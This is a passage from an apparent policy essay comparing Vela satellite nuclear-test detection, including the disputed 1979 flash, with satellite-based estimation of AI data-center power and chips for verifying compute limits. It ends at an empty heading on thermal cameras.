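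The time of the second peak gives another estimate. Barasch calls this estimate less accurate, and Wright and De Geer report that the time is less well defined for explosions below about 100 kilotons. If the two estimates disagree badly, the flash probably did not come from a bomb. Both relations apply only below an altitude of about 30 kilometers, and explosions at ground level need a correction. Higher up, where the air is thinner, the double flash no longer appears in this form, so monitors have to rely more on the radiation detectors.

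### Why Barasch called the flash unmistakable

Barasch's review, published in November 1979, argues that nothing in nature could imitate the double flash of a nuclear explosion. Two months earlier, a Vela satellite had recorded a double flash whose cause experts still dispute. The second peak of a one-kiloton explosion radiates about 10¹² joules, a quarter of the explosion's energy, in half a second. Its power reaches about 4 × 10¹² watts, roughly three times what all American power stations together can produce today.

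Lightning was the natural candidate for a false alarm, because it is common and a flash can contain several strokes. Barasch considered "superbolts", rare strokes that emit about 10⁹ joules of visible light in a very short pulse. To imitate the double flash, an ordinary stroke would have to come first, followed by a superbolt that lasted about 100 milliseconds. Nobody had observed a superbolt that long, but Barasch granted the possibility for the sake of argument. Its power would be

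10⁹ joules ÷ 0.1 seconds = 10¹⁰ watts,

which is 400 times less than that of the one-kiloton explosion. Barasch accepted that some natural or artificial sources could match the explosion's power and that others could match its duration, but knew of none that matched both.

Later observations have narrowed the gap in power between lightning and a nuclear explosion. *New studies shine light on bright lightning superbolts* (2020), a news release from AGU, a society of earth and space scientists, reports a stroke of more than 3 trillion watts, close to Barasch's figure for a one-kiloton bomb. It also describes a flash that spread over several hundred kilometers and lasted nearly seven seconds. Both examples fit Barasch's rule, because the 3-trillion-watt flash was a single brief stroke. If it lasted a millisecond, it released about 3 × 10⁹ joules, some 300 times less than the bomb.

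Large meteors are a more serious exception, which Barasch did not discuss. In *Analysis of the Marshall Islands Fireball of February 1, 1994*, Tagliaferri, Spalding and colleagues describe an object that entered the atmosphere over the Pacific and radiated about 1.3 × 10¹³ joules of visible light, 13 times as much as Barasch's one-kiloton explosion. If it radiated this light within three seconds, its average power was greater than the explosion's peak power. The object also broke up, and two pieces detonated at different altitudes. Because it was traveling at about 24 kilometers per second, the detonations must have been at least half a second apart.

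A meteor of this kind can match a small bomb in power and duration, so Barasch's test is not enough on its own. The shape of the flash is better evidence, because a meteor takes much longer than a fraction of a millisecond to reach its first peak, and there is no reason for the timing of its later peaks to fit the yield curves for a bomb.

According to Wright and De Geer, non-nuclear events such as lightning and cosmic rays triggered the satellites' bhangmeters hundreds of thousands of times. Analysts could explain all but between 70 and several hundred of these triggers.

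### The discovery of gamma-ray bursts

A signal with no known natural source may still have one, because new instruments often reveal new phenomena. The Vela bhangmeters provided the first evidence of superbolts, unusually bright lightning flashes that scientists reported in 1977. The satellites' radiation detectors had already led to the more surprising discovery of gamma-ray bursts.

On 2 July 1967 the fourth pair of Vela satellites recorded a burst of gamma rays, which also triggered detectors on the third pair. At Los Alamos, Ray Klebesadel and colleagues kept files of events that had triggered the detectors but were clearly not nuclear explosions. Klebesadel and Roy Olson found the 1967 burst in 1969, while reviewing old data shortly before the launch of the fifth pair. The satellites that recorded it could not time its arrival precisely enough to show where it came from.

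*Observations of Gamma-Ray Bursts of Cosmic Origin* (1973), by Klebesadel, Ian Strong and Olson, reported 16 bursts that two later pairs of Vela satellites recorded between July 1969 and July 1972. The bursts lasted from less than a tenth of a second to about 30 seconds, and some had several separate peaks. The satellites' neutron and charged-particle detectors registered nothing unusual during the bursts. This ruled out a shower of particles as the cause, and the absence of neutrons was also evidence against a bomb.

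The scientists worked out directions from differences in arrival time. Light needs 0.8 seconds to cross the orbit, a distance of about 240,000 kilometers. If a burst reaches two satellites on opposite sides at the same moment, its source lies at right angles to the line between them. In general,

cos *θ* = (difference in arrival time) ÷ 0.8 seconds,

where *θ* is the angle between that line and the direction of the source. A difference of 0.4 seconds gives 60 degrees. One pair of satellites therefore narrows the source to a circle on the sky, and a third satellite adds another circle, which crosses the first at two points.

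These measurements ruled out the earth and the sun as sources. An explosion near the earth would be almost equally far from all four satellites, so its radiation would reach them almost simultaneously. The satellites recorded each burst at about equal strength, so the sources had to be far away compared with the size of the orbit. Klebesadel and colleagues estimated that they were at least several million kilometers away. Astronomers later established that the bursts come from other galaxies.

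Bonnell and Klebesadel attribute the six years between the first recorded burst and its publication to false triggers. The earlier satellites produced so many that the team wanted to confirm its results with several satellites and more observations. Popular accounts often blame military secrecy, but Bonnell and Klebesadel say neither the data nor the discovery was classified. Although Klebesadel was defending his own team's conduct, the 1973 paper supports their explanation. The sixth pair, with modified detectors, produced only 47 records in two years, and 22 of those were responses to the 16 published bursts. Soon afterward, two NASA scientists confirmed the discovery with an instrument meant for studying solar flares.

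The satellites' designers did not know about this part of the background, even though scientists had recommended measuring natural radiation in space as early as 1959. The bursts caused no diplomatic crisis because the satellites carried several kinds of detector and the signals did not look like those of a bomb. But the scientists needed four years to establish roughly where the bursts came from, and a government that suspected a treaty violation would have wanted an answer much sooner. Monitors of AI computing would also face a changing background, because companies alter their chips, cooling systems and commercial work from year to year.

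### Performance and successors

*VELA – A Space System Success Story* (Acta Astronautica, 1993) reports that the satellites had recovered data from about 40 events by 1984. Conner wrote in 1977 that they had detected many foreign explosions in the atmosphere. By the time the satellites had optical sensors, only France and China were openly testing in the atmosphere, and neither had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Leaving aside the disputed flash, the satellites detected no violations of the treaty.

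The French and Chinese tests gave analysts real explosions on which to check their instruments. They showed that the sensors worked on tests that nobody was trying to hide, but they provide less evidence about whether the satellites would detect a small bomb that a state deliberately tested under cloud in a remote place. The number of detections also doesn't show how many explosions the satellites missed.

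The satellites lasted far longer than planned. The first six had a design life of six months, and according to the U.S. Space Force even the least successful of them ran for ten times as long. The next six had a design life of 18 months, and one ran for 15 years. Duplicate components helped, as did a contract that allowed the manufacturer, TRW, a fee of up to 14.9 percent for excellent results and only 1.55 percent for poor ones. But by 1977, Conner reported, some instruments on the four newest satellites had deteriorated, although the satellites still worked. That December, one of the four ran out of the propellant that kept it pointed at the earth, so it could no longer monitor the atmosphere.

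The United States had already begun to move the mission to satellites built mainly for other tasks. In the 1970s it put nuclear sensors on its missile-warning satellites, which stayed above the same part of the earth. Since April 1980 it has also put them on GPS navigation satellites, which orbit about 12,550 miles up. There are now about 30 GPS satellites, so several can record the same explosion.

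GPS satellites are especially useful for locating explosions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia sends sensors into space to detect nuclear blasts globally* explains that their synchronized atomic clocks make it possible to locate a flash accurately, whether it comes from lightning or a bomb. The principle is the same as for the gamma-ray bursts, but the timing is far better. The later Vela satellites could time the start of a burst to about 0.2 seconds, in which light travels 60,000 kilometers, compared with 300 meters in a millionth of a second.

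The current GPS sensor package, the Global Burst Detector, records visible light, X-rays, charged particles and the radio pulse from an explosion. Sandia Lab News' *Space-based nuclear detonation detection mission endures* reports that the last package in a series of eight was launched in May 2025 and that the first of the next series is due to launch in 2027. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced in July that it had delivered the fifth package of the new series.

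Engineers spent 12 years designing and testing that series. Its new optical sensor has about a million pixels and can take tens of thousands of images per second, which should help to separate explosions from false signals, still a problem after six decades. Computers process the data first. *Global nuclear detonation detection system keeps watch on the world*, another article from the Sandia laboratory, describes how Air Force operators must then quickly decide whether to report an event to their superiors or attribute it to lightning or a faulty sensor.

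## The unexplained flash of 1979

At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, two bhangmeters on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash. The satellite was about 110,000 kilometers above the South Atlantic, and the light seemed to come from that ocean or the southern Indian Ocean. No government had announced a nuclear test. American officials soon suspected South Africa and Israel, both of which had joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

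The timing of the flash fitted a small nuclear explosion. According to Wright and De Geer, the minimum between the peaks came at about 5 milliseconds and the second peak at about 53. A 5-millisecond minimum implies a yield of 3.3 kilotons under the square-root rule and 1.4 under the cube-root theory. The CIA consulted Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos; Stephen Lukasik, a former director of DARPA; and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb. They put the yield at 1.5 to 2 kilotons. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016), a collection of declassified documents, reports that the three found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, although the two sensors agreed less well than usual. Garwin wrote that he would bet two to one that the flash came from a bomb.

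### The search for a second record

No other satellite recorded the flash. Vela 6911's twin could no longer monitor the atmosphere after it ran out of propellant in 1977. The Air Force then stopped the maneuvers that kept the remaining three satellites properly spaced, which left gaps in their coverage. The other two working Velas detected nothing, and neither did two missile-warning satellites with bhangmeters, whose view partly overlapped with that of Vela 6911. Wright and De Geer suggest that the flash was outside their view or under thick cloud. The first nuclear sensors on GPS satellites were launched seven months after the flash.

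Vela 6911 was ten years old, and its receiver for the radio pulse from an explosion had failed. The 1979 flash was also too faint to trigger the satellite's separate instrument for locating flashes. *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (Garwin, 2019) explains that officials therefore had to locate the flash by elimination. They reasoned that it must have come from somewhere that Vela 6911 could see and the other satellites could not. That area stretched from Angola almost to the South Pole, and from the waters off South America to the Crozet Islands in the Indian Ocean. The reasoning assumes that the other satellites would have recorded any flash in their view. If cloud could have hidden the flash from them, the flash might have come from outside this area.

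The Air Force took several days to send aircraft to collect radioactive debris, and they found none. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* reports that John Deutch, the undersecretary of energy in 1979, called the handling of this task "chillingly bad" at a 2019 conference of former officials and scientists. Seismographs did not confirm an explosion. In November a New Zealand laboratory reported short-lived radioactive material in rainwater, but ten days later it announced that its samples had been contaminated.

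### Why the White House panel doubted the signal

In late October, Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed eight scientists to assess the evidence. Jack Ruina, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT and another former director of DARPA, chaired the panel. Its members included Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, who twenty years earlier had led the first American study of detecting tests in space.

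The panel's main objection concerned the second pulse. Vela 6911's two bhangmeters differed in sensitivity but pointed the same way, so for light from the distant earth, each reading on one should have matched a single reading on the other. If one sensor read 10 when the other read 20, it should read 10 again whenever the other returned to 20, whether the flash was brightening or fading. The panel plotted the two readings against each other for 12 earlier nuclear explosions, and each produced a single narrow curve. The first pulse of the 1979 flash followed the same curve, but the second did not. On the more sensitive sensor, the second peak was higher than the first, while on the other sensor the peaks were about equal.

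An object close to the satellite could produce such a mismatch. The sensors were about 30 centimeters apart and had slightly different fields of view, so a nearby object would produce a stronger signal in one than in the other, and the difference would change as the object moved. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. One or a few fast particles might have caused the first pulse and a slower cloud the second. The panel thought the flash was probably another of the satellites' unexplained signals, known as "zoo events".

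*South Atlantic Event* (Press, 1980), a January memo, reported that the panel could not determine whether the flash came from a bomb. In its final report, completed in May, the panel judged that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". Press gave three reasons in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* when he sent the report to the director of the CIA: the lack of persuasive corroboration, earlier non-nuclear signals that partly resembled explosions, and discrepancies in the flash itself.

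The lack of corroboration weighed heavily because, according to Press's January memo, other evidence had confirmed every previous signal from a nuclear explosion. But most of those explosions were open French and Chinese tests. A secret two-kiloton test in a remote southern ocean would leave much less evidence, and by Gilpatric's 1963 estimates it would have been far too small for the older network to identify reliably. Parts of that network had improved by 1979, but the absence of debris and seismic waves was still weak evidence against a nuclear explosion.

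### Could debris imitate a bomb?

Government laboratories and their contractors tested the alternatives. According to Wright and De Geer, one study found that a single reflecting object could reproduce both records only under very specific conditions. It had to be about a millimeter across, start about two meters from the satellite, and drift away at one meter per second while rotating in a particular way. It also needed a tiny flat facet to produce the first pulse and an uneven surface to make the sensors disagree. The study called this "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason". If two meteoroids were responsible, they would have had to pass within about ten milliseconds of each other, which analysts expected to happen once in a billion years.

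These studies did not model the panel's preferred explanation, a cloud of debris from an impact. Wright and De Geer examined it in 2017 using later research on high-speed collisions. Vela 6911 had 26 sides, 24 of them covered in solar panels, and the bhangmeters were on the side facing the earth. Only an impact on one of the six solar panels next to that side could have sent debris promptly into the bhangmeters' field of view. Most of the material from such an impact flies off at right angles to the solar panel, which would have carried it away from the bhangmeters. The rest leaves as hundreds or thousands of particles, with no obvious reason to separate into two groups.

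Wright and De Geer attribute the mismatch to background light distorting the more sensitive sensor's reading, as a Sandia analyst had suggested in 1980. The bhangmeters normally canceled out sunlight reflected from the earth, but they stopped doing so once a flash triggered them. The changing background was then added to the signal as the satellite rotated. The effect appeared in the records of all confirmed explosions, usually from about 100 milliseconds onward. In tests of Vela 6911 after the event, it sometimes began at 10 or 20 milliseconds, and once as early as 2. It was consistently stronger on the more sensitive sensor.

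The panel had considered background light and thought it an unlikely cause. It cut off the records of the 12 earlier explosions at the point where the effect began, so its comparison left out parts of their second pulses. It also failed to mention that, between July 1972 and March 1978, a memory fault had erased everything after about the first 30 milliseconds from the satellite's records. The only confirmed explosion that Vela 6911 detected between the repair and the 1979 flash was too faint to trigger the second sensor, so nobody had a record of a recent nuclear explosion to compare with the suspicious part of the signal.

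One of Wright and De Geer's statistical arguments is wrong. In a sample of 83 zoo events, 39 were faint enough to resemble the 1979 flash and 3 lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If these properties are independent, the chance that a zoo event has both is

(39 ÷ 83) × (3 ÷ 83) ≈ 0.017.

A probability of 0.017 means about one event in 59, not one in 5,000 as Wright and De Geer conclude. A sample of 83 should therefore contain one or two such events, so brightness and duration alone do not make the flash exceptional.

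The shape of the signal is better evidence. In the available records, Wright and De Geer found no zoo event in which both sensors showed two peaks with the right timing and brightness for a bomb. Richard Muller, a member of the panel, disagreed at the 2019 conference. He said the panel had learned that double-humped pulses were common, and he put the likelihood of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets". De Geer replied that a Los Alamos report had found only one non-nuclear event of this kind before 1979. Releasing all the zoo records would probably settle the disagreement.

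The nuclear explanation needs special conditions as well. The first peak rose more slowly than that of a French test Wright and De Geer used for comparison. Computer models can reproduce the delay if about eight tonnes of material surrounded the bomb, which suggests an explosion on a barge. But these models treat the material as if it behaved like air. In another calculation, 100 tonnes of seawater around a one-kiloton bomb made the first peak disappear. Wright and De Geer found no published calculation for a steel barge.

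### Underwater sound and radioactive sheep

Press had also asked the Naval Research Laboratory to look for other evidence of an explosion. Berman (2019), the laboratory's former director of research, recalls in a statement titled *The VELA Incident* that about 30 scientists examined recordings from underwater microphones. A deep layer of water can trap low-frequency sound and carry it across an ocean at about 5,000 feet per second. The team compared arrival times at widely separated stations and traced a large signal to the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession about 1,200 miles southeast of the mainland. Part of the sound had apparently bounced off the edge of Antarctica and traveled up the Atlantic.

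Ruina found this route preposterous, according to Berman, who thought the panel did not understand underwater sound. The panel also objected that a CIA sensor that should have detected a nuclear explosion had recorded nothing. Berman's team gave the panel some early findings but did not deliver its 300-page report until 30 June 1980, after the panel had finished its own. The team briefed the panel again that December. Muller says the panel then wrote a supplementary report, which the government has not released.

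The laboratory's report is also secret, so Wright and De Geer's 2018 paper reconstructs its findings from other documents. Their main source for the sound evidence was a letter that Berman wrote after the December briefing. Passages that Garwin copied from the paper describe matching signals, each lasting 8 to 32 seconds, on three underwater microphones. In a narrow band around 12.5 hertz, the signals were more than 22 decibels above the noise, or about 160 times as powerful. Garwin, who had chaired the president's advisory panel on antisubmarine warfare for 16 years, agreed that such data could be decisive. He wrote in 2019 that he "might well" recognize the event as a nuclear explosion if he could review the Navy's report, but not from a description.

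Berman's statement recalled that the explosion had occurred exactly ten minutes before sunrise at the islands' highest point, the timing he expected for a test, and he considered this his "smoking gun". That cannot be right, because Wright and De Geer put the event at 3:53 a.m. local time, 2 hours and 24 minutes before sunrise, and a mountain's height changes the time of sunrise by only minutes. The mistake does not discredit the sound recordings, but it is a reason to want the original report rather than a recollection from 40 years later.

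The other evidence in the 2018 paper is iodine-131, a radioactive product of nuclear fission that collects in the thyroid gland. Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee, who regularly measured thyroid glands from slaughtered animals, found iodine-131 in sheep killed in southeastern Australia in October and November 1979. According to a December 1980 White House intelligence memo published by Burr and Cohen, the October sheep had grazed near Melbourne in an area where rain fell on 26 and 27 September. Debris from the Prince Edward Islands would have had to travel about 8,000 kilometers in four or five days, an average of roughly 75 kilometers per hour, which high-altitude westerly winds can reach.

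Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so the iodine could not have been left over from nuclear tests of previous years. Reactors also make it and hospitals use it, so American intelligence planned to check for industrial or pharmaceutical sources. Panofsky dismissed the measurements because he had seen an unshielded detector in the laboratory, but Wright and De Geer found that the glands had been measured with a different instrument, which had four inches of lead around it. When Van Middlesworth measured the samples again in August 1980, the signal had gone, as it should have if iodine-131 had caused it.

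Garwin complained that a Defense Intelligence Agency representative had treated any data, for or against, as support for an explosion. Investigators risk this when they search many records for anything unusual around a known date. For example, the radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico recorded a ripple in the upper atmosphere with the right speed and direction for an explosion. Wright and De Geer give the odds of a coincidence as 1 in 50, but so many people were searching so many records that one would not be surprising. The Naval Research Laboratory itself rejected the connection between the ripple and the flash.

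A more recent piece of evidence is weaker. Kashkin, Odintsov and Rubleva (2022), in *Impact of nuclear explosions on the ozone layer of the Earth*, report a mark from the shock wave in ozone data that the Nimbus-7 satellite collected 17 minutes after the flash. They assume in their summary that a state had tested a bomb. Nimbus-7 relied on reflected sunlight to measure ozone, but the Prince Edward Islands were still dark at the time.

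On the public evidence, a small nuclear explosion is the more likely explanation. The first pulse closely matches one, and the disagreement over the second pulse has a plausible instrumental cause. The sound and the iodine also support this explanation, and neither depends on the satellite. But the best of this supporting evidence is in documents that outside experts cannot examine, and Wright and De Geer say only that Vela 6911 "probably" detected an explosion.

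### Israel, South Africa or someone else

A bhangmeter records brightness, which can't identify a bomb's owner, so officials had to infer the culprit from location, capability and motive. They first suspected South Africa, which was close to the area where the flash was thought to have occurred and had a uranium enrichment plant. In 1977 a Soviet satellite had also found what appeared to be a nuclear test site in South Africa's part of the Kalahari Desert. South Africa denied any knowledge of a test.

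It is doubtful that South Africa had a usable bomb in September 1979. John Despres, then the CIA's national intelligence officer for nonproliferation, told the 2019 conference that the country did not have enough enriched uranium for the device it had designed. Anna-Mart van Wyk, a South African historian, thought it had enough uranium for a test but agreed that it had no complete device. Burr and Cohen add that American intelligence specialists thought South Africa could not build a bomb with such a low yield.

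Israel was more capable. American intelligence had concluded in 1974 that Israel possessed a few nuclear weapons. Israel had also received uranium from South Africa in exchange for a small amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some weapons. In February 1980 Dan Raviv of CBS reported that Israel had carried out the test with South African help. He relied on an unpublished book by two Israeli journalists and on an Israeli politician, Eliyahu Speiser. Anselm Yaron, an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT, hinted to Ruina at something similar. Ruina told officials in Washington, who dismissed it as speculative.

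Carter wrote in his diary on 27 February 1980 that there was "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb at sea near South Africa. Stansfield Turner, his director of central intelligence, later told Cohen that he had always thought so too. But Space.com's *The Vela Incident* quotes Tyler Drumheller, a retired CIA officer, who wrote in 2006 that his sources had provided "incontrovertible evidence" of a South African test. These accounts conflict over whose bomb it was, although a joint operation would explain some of the confusion.

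No intercepted message, captured document or official admission has become public. Deutch and Bobby Inman, who directed the National Security Agency in 1979, both denied that the agency had intercepted anything relevant. Cohen replied that Israel would have involved very few people and that they would have been careful. That is reasonable, but it also means that investigators can infer very little from the absence of messages. The leading hypothesis is that Israel was responsible, with South African help. The evidence for this is mostly capability, opportunity and second-hand accounts, and it is considerably weaker than the evidence that there was an explosion.

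### What Washington stood to lose

The Carter administration had strong reasons to hope the flash was not a bomb. Carter had brokered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel only six months earlier, and American law could have required sanctions against Israel for a nuclear test. Officials also worried about negotiations over the future of Rhodesia and their attempt to persuade South Africa to accept nuclear inspections. In October 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's special representative on nonproliferation, warned that disclosure could lead African states to demand broader sanctions against South Africa. He also thought that doing nothing could make Pakistan and India harder to deter.

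The documents show that the panel's findings were convenient. In January 1980 Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, sent diplomats in South Africa the panel's inconclusive verdict with instructions to resume nuclear talks. According to a White House memo that month, some officials wanted to discuss the intelligence agencies' objections again, partly so that the report would not look like a "whitewash for political reasons". By then the CIA had put the probability of a nuclear test at 90 percent or more. In June Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, privately called the report a whitewash.

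The claim that the administration pressed the panel to reach its conclusion is an inference. Berman believes that the White House buried his report for political reasons, but he also describes Ruina as a decent man who honestly believed the panel's findings. Alden Mullins, a former analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the 2019 conference that Ruina had described his job as finding out whether there was any explanation other than a bomb. That matches the panel's written task, which was to review the supporting data and investigate natural causes and false alarms, but it does not show that anyone dictated the answer. Most of the correspondence between Press, Ruina and Carter's national security adviser is still secret.

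Garwin and Muller firmly denied any pressure. Garwin wrote that he and the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings. He had himself proposed a review by skeptical experts in October 1979, when he still thought a bomb was the more likely explanation. Despres offered a more convincing account of how politics might have mattered, in which nobody needed to press the scientists because the government would act only on stronger proof than the intelligence could supply. When a panel of honest specialists answered "not proven," the government had a reason not to act.

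Other governments could not check that answer against the satellite's data, because Vela belonged to the United States. The United States told its closest allies about the flash within days, but briefed the Soviet Union only after the story reached the press in late October. Ivan Morozov, a Soviet nuclear official, told an American diplomat that he thought the signal was genuine and that South Africa was probably responsible. He also doubted that the US government really wanted to know what had happened.

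## What satellites can measure at a known data center

Once analysts know the address of a large data center, they can photograph it from space for as long as it stands. This makes it easier to study than the 1979 flash, which investigators could not observe again and never located exactly. The photographs show fairly well what a company has built, and analysts can use them to roughly estimate how much electricity its computers can use. Satellites cannot see the computing itself because it happens indoors.

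### What shows from above

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to move out of the building. In a modern AI data center this takes so much equipment that most of it usually stands on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, uses this equipment to estimate the size of the world's largest AI data centers, and explains how in its *Methodology*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), by a professional imagery analyst, lists broadly the same things to look for.

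| Feature | Appearance from above | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Rectangular units with fans on top | Some types stand indoors |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin boxes without fans | Their total capacity may be far below the site's peak demand |
| Substation | A gray slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | Often inside a building in China and in hot, dry countries |
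| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites get their power from distant plants instead |

No single feature identifies a data center, since factories have substations and hospitals have generators. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Analysts can recognize most of these features in images whose pixels cover 50 centimeters of ground, but they need pixels of about 30 centimeters to count the fans on a cooling unit. Such images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels, which are good enough to follow land clearing and new roofs.

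Construction is the easiest thing to track. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, close the roof and walls, and install the cooling and power equipment, and each stage is visible from above. A data center usually takes between 18 and 30 months from concept to commissioning. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of server racks the company plans to install. The hardest date to determine is when the computers start working. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a record of one site in Nebraska, lists the first building as operational from April 2024 because by then its roof had been finished for six months and the equipment around it had looked complete for five.

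A satellite photograph can't show how many chips a data center contains, what type they are, or how busy they are. The customer is often unknown too, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity under agreements they may keep secret. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other ones.

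### From fans to chips

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told the news site 404 Media that the group is interested in cooling equipment because it is a useful clue to a site's power, which is often not reported (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). The power figure can then be used to estimate the amount of computing and the cost.

Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products, then gives the heat that one unit can remove. From this they calculate

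IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead is slightly more than one, because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The analysts estimate the power of the whole facility by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better information.

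One of the Google buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI could check this against a permit document, which put the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW.

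The estimate from the photograph was within 1 percent of this. But the permit confirms only the cooling capacity, not the computers' power. Epoch AI puts the IT power of each of the three Omaha buildings at only 79 MW. It assumes a cooling overhead of at most 1.2 at Google sites, so the formula alone would have given at least 175 MW per building. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for the hottest days. An analyst with only the photograph could have overestimated the computers' power by a factor of more than two.

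The next step is to convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment).

For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI sets this overhead at 1.74 to allow for networking, memory and other hardware. If each chip drew 1,000 watts, a 79 MW building would hold about 45,000 of them. Multiplying that number by the speed of one chip gives the building's total computing speed.

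The type of chip is usually an assumption, which Epoch AI bases on the owner, the opening date and estimates of which chips each company was buying about three months earlier. This assumption greatly affects the estimates for the Omaha buildings, which could look much the same from above. Epoch AI estimates that the first building, which opened in 2024 with 79 MW of IT power, has 40,000 H100-equivalents, and that the third, which opened in mid-2026 with the same power, has 111,000 because Google's newer chips do more work per watt. It expects a fifth building in 2028 to have about 400,000, also with 79 MW.

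Under the illustrative threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 290,000 H100-days, the first building could finish a forbidden training run in a week and the third in less than three days. Even a 50 MW site, small for Epoch AI's database, would need only four to twelve days, depending on its chips. Satellite estimates of capacity therefore could not show that a large site was complying with such a limit. They would be more useful for checking a limit on the size of data centers, or for ruling out a run too large for the site to finish in the time available.

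### How far off the estimates can be

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the real capacity of a cooling unit could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, the model's predictions ranged from 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with these reference data, so the data do not test it independently.

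Epoch AI estimates that each of its figures for IT power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it lists a site at 100 MW, the real figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the type of chip would add further error to an estimate of the site's computing power.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the coolers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW. They were air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat for a fan of the same size. The analysts could tell something was wrong because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building that size. A mistake that only doubled the estimate for an ordinary building would be harder to notice.

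Standard Amazon Web Services buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's model does not cover them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. But under a treaty, an operator who wanted to understate a site's capacity would have a reason to keep using the design.

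American sites are also unusually well documented. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on the power of each building, including direct reports of capacity and calculations from the chips and the cooling equipment. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. A government watching a rival's data centers might lack building permits and company reports, or have reason to distrust them.

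Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database of 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The database now has 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The missing share may not be secret, since Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and most of those it has covered are in the United States. It learns of many sites from announcements and news reports, then uses satellite images to locate them precisely. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images are well suited to finding data centers without such leads.

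### Comparing photographs with a company's claims

The Federation tested ordinary satellite photographs on two sites. One was a 100 MW data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day supports this, clearly showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna had originally said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but its April announcement gave December 2026 for the first phase, which fitted the images much better.

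The photographs showed that Khazna had exaggerated its progress, although the Federation acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". A treaty would have to define such terms before anyone could use an image to disprove a declaration. Ajman was also a fairly easy case, because the company had announced the project and was exaggerating. A state that wanted to break a limit would be more likely to understate what it had built.

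The other site was Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The local utility had published a satellite image marking one substation of 8 MW and the location of another that would supply 150 MW. A later image showed a third, about as large as the second, so the Federation's analyst inferred that it could supply another 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcements, which gave a total of 300 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published figure but is too wide to show whether xAI was obeying, say, a 350 MW limit.

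Counting the gas turbines at Colossus gave a clearer result. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation argues that a satellite could have found the extra turbines in the first place. That matters for a treaty because a government usually cannot send an airplane over a foreign rival's data center. The count worked so well because the turbines stood outdoors and the rule limited their number, but analysts checking a limit on training would have nothing as easy to count.

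Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As the Federation summarizes their argument, the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from an image. The Federation replies that images can still verify visible equipment and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity.

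This reply concedes most of the argument. Epoch AI's work since then has weakened the doubt about power, but it estimates capacity rather than actual use. Epoch AI reports that data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, and a photograph of a cooling tower does not show where in that range a site is. The doubts about the number and type of chips remain. Epoch AI relies on sales records and company statements for this information, so its estimates of computing capacity are only partly based on satellite measurements.

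### What thermal cameras add

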